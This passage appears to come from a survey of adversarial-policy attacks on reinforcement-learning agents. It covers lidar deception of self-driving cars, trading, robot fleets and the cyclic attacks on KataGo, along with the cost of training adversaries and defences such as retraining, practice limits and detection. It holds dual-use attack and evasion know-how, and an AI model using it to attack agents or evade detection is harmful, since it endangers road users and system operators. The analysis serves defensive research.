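*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another attack that falls between the two categories. Researchers placed pieces of cardboard near a vehicle. A test car's lidar detected the cardboard, and the car then made errors in perceiving the vehicle and predicting its path. Nobody had falsified a reading, since the cardboard was really there, but there was no hostile agent either. An attacker would need only the access of an ordinary passer-by.

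Interfering with the lidar itself is harder. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), an attack that hides objects from a moving car's lidar succeeded in 167 of 200 attempts, but the attacker had to be within 4 metres and the car was travelling at less than 10 km/h. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive a real vehicle's lidar, again only at low speed, in clear, dry weather and with one family of sensors. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes its method as the first practical lidar-spoofing attack on the systems that self-driving vehicles use to work out where they are.

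Deceiving the sensor may not be enough to cause an accident. According to the review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only under certain conditions. For instance, the car has to rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, and the interference has to continue with few breaks.

In one scenario in *PhantomLiDAR*, the attacker follows the victim closely in another car. This attacker has to join the traffic and also interfere with the lidar, so tampering can't be easier than joining in this case. An attacker who uses a sticker on a parked car or a mirror beside the road doesn't need to be in traffic. On the road, then, joining is easier than precise tampering, but crude tampering may be just as easy as joining.

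### Financial markets

Anyone with a brokerage account can send orders to a market, though an attacker risks money whenever somebody accepts one. To alter the data a rival's trading program receives about other people's orders, or the orders it sends, the attacker would have to break into the exchange, the rival's systems or the connection between them.

Joining is therefore easier than tampering, but it isn't anonymous. Exchanges keep records that let investigators trace orders to accounts. In the United States, it has been illegal since 2010 to place orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Traders call this "spoofing", but it is more like a policy-level attack than GPS spoofing, because the orders are real and the other programs observe them accurately.

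Gleave and colleagues use trading only as an illustration. The example is good evidence about access, but it doesn't show that an adversarial policy would work against a trading program.

### A closed robot fleet

In a warehouse, one company owns all the robots and controls who comes in. An outsider would have to smuggle in another robot, and the staff would probably notice it. An employee could block an aisle, but could just as easily put a sticker on a robot's camera. For an insider, joining the environment has no obvious advantage over tampering with an agent.

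For everyone else, the company's network may be the easiest way in. Ships are a loose parallel, since hackers can compromise one without having a ship of their own. RNTF's *Two US-bound ships hacked* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two vessels bound for the United States because hackers had apparently compromised them. But ships have crews, and reaching some of a ship's computers doesn't necessarily give a hacker control of its movements.

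In the warehouse tests of Andam and colleagues, each of the four simulated robots observes between 71 and 351 numbers describing the squares around it. A precise attack would have to change those numbers individually, which a sticker or a false GPS signal couldn't do, so the attacker would need access to the robots' software or to the data they receive. With that access, the attacker could disturb all four robots at once, whereas a smuggled robot can be in only one place.

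It is unclear what the operator would notice. Andam and colleagues leave detection in real systems to future work, but they argue that a constrained attacker is more likely to slow a team down than to disable it. Longer runs waste energy and computing time, and the operator could easily mistake a modest slowdown for an ordinary fault.

Some fleets with a single owner are not closed in this sense. A company's delivery drones share the sky with other people's aircraft, so a stranger could fly a drone among them. This makes it easier to join the environment as a bystander, but not to join the fleet as a teammate.

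### Online games

On a public game server, an attacker can become a program's opponent just by starting a match, as the expert who beat a KataGo bot on the server KGS did. The attacker would have to break into the server or the computer running the program to alter what the program observes or the moves it makes.

The server's operator has a record of every game, and a bot's owner can see that the bot keeps losing to one player. But losing to legal moves isn't evidence of an attack, and the operator may have no rule against a strange strategy. Breaking into a server is a crime in most countries and would get a player banned if anyone found out.

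An attacker can join as a bystander less often, because an ordinary two-player match has no room for a third party. Peng and colleagues name StarCraft and Civilization as examples of games with several parties, and they assume an open environment in which the attacker can add neutral agents at any time. Some online games put strangers on the same team, so an attacker could also join as a teammate, but a team of agents that trained together would rarely play with strangers.

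### Where the premise holds

How hard it is to join, compared with tampering, depends on both the setting and the position that the attacker wants:

| Setting | Opponent's or bystander's place | Teammate's place |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Easier than precise tampering, but not clearly easier than crude tampering | Usually requires breaking into a vehicle |
| Financial market | Easier than tampering | Usually requires breaking into a firm's systems |
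| Closed robot fleet | Not clearly easier than tampering | Requires breaking into a robot |
| Online game | Easier than tampering, if the game has such a place | Open only if the game puts strangers on the same team |

Joining the environment is easier than tampering with an agent for opponents and bystanders in most open settings, but generally not for teammates or in closed settings. AMI and the traitor attacks are policy-level attacks, but ease of joining makes them realistic only against teams that accept strangers, such as the computing cluster. Against any other team, the attacker has to compromise a machine first, and could then alter that machine's observations or actions instead of its policy.

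## What interaction alone can achieve and what it costs

An attacker who has placed an agent in the victims' environment still has to train a policy for it. The fourth premise is that interacting with the victims is enough to do this. It was enough in the robot games of Gleave and colleagues, but the attacker there could practise without limit against victims that never changed, and a real attacker may have neither advantage.

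### How much practice an adversary needs

The table compares the practice that three black-box adversaries had with the training of their victims.

| Attack | Adversary's practice (steps) | Victims' training (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, predators and prey | About 20,000 | About 700,000 |
| Gleave and colleagues, robot games | 20 million | 680 to 1,360 million |
| Casper and colleagues, football | 50 million | 50 million |

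The Misalign attack of Andam and colleagues, which perturbs observations, needs recordings of only 1,000 to 5,000 steps. If a real robot took ten steps a second, recording 5,000 steps would take about eight minutes, while the three amounts of practice in the table would take 33 minutes, 23 days and 58 days.

The real totals are higher because Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and kept the best, which took 100 million steps per victim. They also chose some of their training settings by trying 100 random combinations on two of the games. A later attacker can copy the settings but may still need several training runs.

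Some perturbation attacks, such as AdapAM and the perturbing network of Zhang and Chen, also need long training through interaction. Misalign avoids this by training a network on recordings, but a policy-level attacker can't do the same because it can't compute a gradient through the victim and the environment.

Practice is also harder to hide than recording. Someone who taps the sensor feeds of the two robots at the doors can record them during their normal work, but the third robot has to take part, and it will do so badly at first. In Ma and colleagues' game, 20,000 steps are about 800 chases. If one attempt to meet at a door takes two minutes, 800 attempts would keep an unfamiliar robot near the doors for about 27 hours.

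A simulator avoids most of these problems. The 23 days of practice for the robot games take eight hours in simulation, and Ma and colleagues trained their attackers in an average of 25 or 46 minutes, depending on the learning algorithm, compared with 18 or 32 hours for the victims. Simulated crashes do no damage, and nobody sees them. But the simulator has to contain the victims, so only an attacker with a private copy of their policies, or a good imitation, can practice in simulation instead of against the real system.

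An attacker may be able to learn more from each real step. *SEBA* (2025), an attack that perturbs the images an agent receives, trains a "world model", a network that predicts the next image and reward, and uses it to generate several imagined steps to learn from for every real one. A policy-level attacker could try this too, but its world model would also have to predict how the victim reacts to behaviour it has never encountered, which is what the attacker is trying to find out. SEBA avoids part of this difficulty by querying the real victim for its actions in one stage of training.

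### What seeing inside the victim is worth

Casper and colleagues measured how much training an attacker saves by seeing the victim's internals. They trained 20 victims in Google Research Football, then trained four kinds of adversary against each victim for 50 million steps. The first kind saw only the pitch. At every step, the second also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its future reward, the third saw the activations in the last layer from which the victim's network computes both, and the fourth saw all of this.

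Each kind of information could help in its own way. The action probabilities give the adversary a glimpse of the victim's next move. The reward estimate saves it from learning its own from scratch, because in a game that is close to zero-sum

V_adversary(s) ≈ −V_victim(s)

The activations are a compact description of the match that the victim took 50 million steps to learn.

All three kinds of white-box adversary improved faster than the black-box one and ended up stronger. The two that had access to the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million. With 20 victims, the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

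A policy-level attack therefore doesn't need the victim's internals, but they help a lot. They are harder to use in a real attack than in this experiment, because the adversary needs them during the match as well as in training. An attacker with stolen weights could run a copy of the victim during the match, but only if the attacker sees what the victim sees. Both players see the whole pitch in this football game, but a warehouse robot's activations depend on sensor readings that an outsider doesn't have.

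Developers have access to their own agents' internals, so they can search for weaknesses with a white-box adversary, which needs perhaps a tenth as much practice as a black-box one. A developer who tests only with black-box adversaries may miss a weakness that a more patient attacker will find.

Developers can also start a simulated game from any position, which an opponent in a real match can't do. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses this to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong football agent, without training an adversary. The method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. It collects situations in which some other trained policy would do much better than TiZero, makes small changes to them, and keeps the changes that widen the gap. It found, for example, situations where TiZero made mistakes involving the offside rule. Some of the situations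 may never come up in a real match, so this test can supplement a trained adversary but not replace it.

### Retraining the victim

Like Ma and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues assume a fixed victim because developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a model after validating it. Gleave and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining the victim.

In this test, the adversary initially beat the runner from You Shall Not Pass in 87 per cent of games. One copy of the runner then trained only against the adversary. Another trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. The adversary's win rate against both copies fell to about 10 per cent, but the first copy could no longer play well against a normal blocker. The second did better, although the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

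Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner, which neither had trained against. The original adversary made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Retraining seems to have made the runner harder to confuse, which is an improvement even though it kept losing.

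Ma and colleagues tried three defences for their predators. In the first, they retrained the predators against the attack for five rounds, but the attack still worked. In the second, the predators switched between several policies. When the attacker could practise against all of these policies, the effect of the attack changed by less than 0.3 per cent in every test. The attacker still had a fixed target, as it did against the kicker that chose at random between two policies.

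Switching helped more when the attacker had practised against only a third of the policies. Over 30 tests, the attack lost about 13 per cent of its effect on average. The largest loss was 43 per cent, and in four tests the attack became slightly stronger. The policies apparently shared most of their weaknesses, so Ma and colleagues recommend making them more diverse and replacing them from time to time. The third defence, continuing to fine-tune the predators during deployment, had little effect, probably because the policies hardly changed.

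Some defences, such as PATROL, come with a mathematical guarantee. PATROL tries to move a victim closer to a Nash equilibrium, but Peng and colleagues point out that its theory covers only two-agent zero-sum games. They accept that PATROL could stop a version of their attack with one victim and one adversary if the defender knew about the attacker's agent in advance, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a road with many cars that have different owners.

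### Three defences for Go programs

The most thorough test of a changing victim comes from Go. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded to the cyclic attack by training the program against it. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, about 0.1 per cent of KataGo's practice games since December 2022 have started from positions where the attack is already under way. The updated program beat the original adversary.

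Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The second was a simulated arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network is convolutional, so it works out the state of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings of stones.

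In each case, Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the finished program. The last column compares the computing time spent on each adversary with that spent on its victim.

| Victim | Visits per move | Won by the adversary (%) | Adversary's share of the victim's compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
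| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

(The original attack comes out at 10 per cent here rather than 14 because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of KataGo's own training higher.)

All three defences failed against new adversaries, though they made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. None of the new adversaries matched the original's 97 per cent win rate. The arms race also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With equal search, the undefended program beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games.

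Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one, with rings of a different size or different stones inside. The exception is the attack that achieved the 91 per cent result against the December 2023 version. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, which the rule against repeating a board position forbids. Human amateurs can avoid all these traps almost every time.

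The transformer result shows that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. But the 78 per cent figure is poor evidence that attacks need little computing time, because the adversary used more than four times as much as its victim.

Wu explains in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* why patches don't generalise. Fights around a ring of stones differ in the size of the ring, the state of the groups inside and outside it, the number of free points around each group, and much else. There are far too many combinations to list, and they rarely come up when KataGo plays against itself, so it has many separate flaws. Any one adversary learns to exploit one or two of them and gains nothing by learning others, so a defence trained on its games repairs only those.

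Every adversary in these experiments could query its victim's network, so the experiments don't test interaction alone. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the defended KataGo won 13 per cent when it played without search. Removing search took away both its queries and its ability to look ahead, so it isn't clear how much the queries contributed.

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers in one network looks more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested such a network against the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, playing each 30 times. The adversary won 24 per cent of these games, compared with 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. But nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's patched versions also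 did well against the old adversary before losing to new ones. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play, which makes them harder to compare with KataGo.

### Updates, limits and detection

A defender can also make practice more expensive. Suppose that an attacker needs n practice episodes, can play q of them per day, and faces a victim that changes every T days. The attack is ready after n/q days and then works for

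T − n/q

days. If this is negative, the attack is never ready in time. The adversary in Ma and colleagues' game needs about 800 episodes. With a limit of ten a day it would be ready after 80 days, so a new policy every two months would keep ahead of it. The cyclic attack on KataGo took about a million games. At 50 games a day, that would take 55 years.

The formula assumes that each update removes the weakness and that the attacker then starts again from scratch. Neither is guaranteed. The fine-tuned predators remained vulnerable to the same attack, and the last adversary in the Go arms race could beat every earlier version of its victim. Attackers can also reuse earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues started the adversary for KataGo's May 2024 version from one that others had trained against the May 2023 version. Training the older adversary took 3,378 GPU-days, and adapting it took only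 293 more. KataGo's own training used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024 alone, nearly all of it on ordinary play.

Updates also create work for the defender, who must validate each new policy and froze the original to avoid doing so. Validation is needed because an update can remove skills the policy already had, as happened with the runner that could no longer handle a normal blocker.

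Limits on practice work only if the developers control access to the victim. An attacker with several accounts can multiply q, and one with a private copy of the victim can ignore the limit. A limit would do little against Misalign, because its attacker can record the team's normal work without playing any episodes. Restricting practice is therefore a stronger defence against policy-level attacks than against some observation-level ones.

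A defender could detect and interrupt either the attack or the practice that precedes it. The attack is hard to recognise from the victim's internals. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversary caused activity in the victims' networks that was highly improbable under a statistical model, but in Sumo Humans, ordinary opponents that were not in the data used to fit the model also caused such activity. An alarm based on this measure would therefore also go off for unfamiliar but harmless opponents.

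Practice on a live system is easier to notice because it takes so long and produces a record. The operator might see an opponent lose thousands of games and then start to win, always in the same odd way. The operator could block that opponent or train the victim on the recorded games. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against one known attack takes relatively little computing time. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing time as learning to resist them. They suggest defences that update the victim while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test any.

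### When practice is enough

The fourth premise holds if the attacker can practise in private against a faithful copy of the victim, and if the weakness lasts longer than the training takes. Victims with published weights usually meet the first condition, but they aren't black boxes. A black-box attacker's best target is a product that customers can take home, such as a team of drones with encrypted policies, because the buyer may be able to practise for months between updates. Practising with real drones is slow and some will crash, so the attack is most plausible for simple tasks that need hundreds of training episodes rather than millions.

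The premise is doubtful for a system that runs on its owner's computers, limits how often anyone can play against it and records every game. No attacker in these experiments trained an adversary under such conditions, so the doubt is based on how much practice attacks have needed elsewhere.

Even there, an attacker may not have to do the practice personally. The Go expert who beat a KataGo bot on a public server had learned the strategy from an adversary's games. Limits on practice make it harder to discover a weakness through the protected system, but they do much less to stop someone who already knows the weakness.
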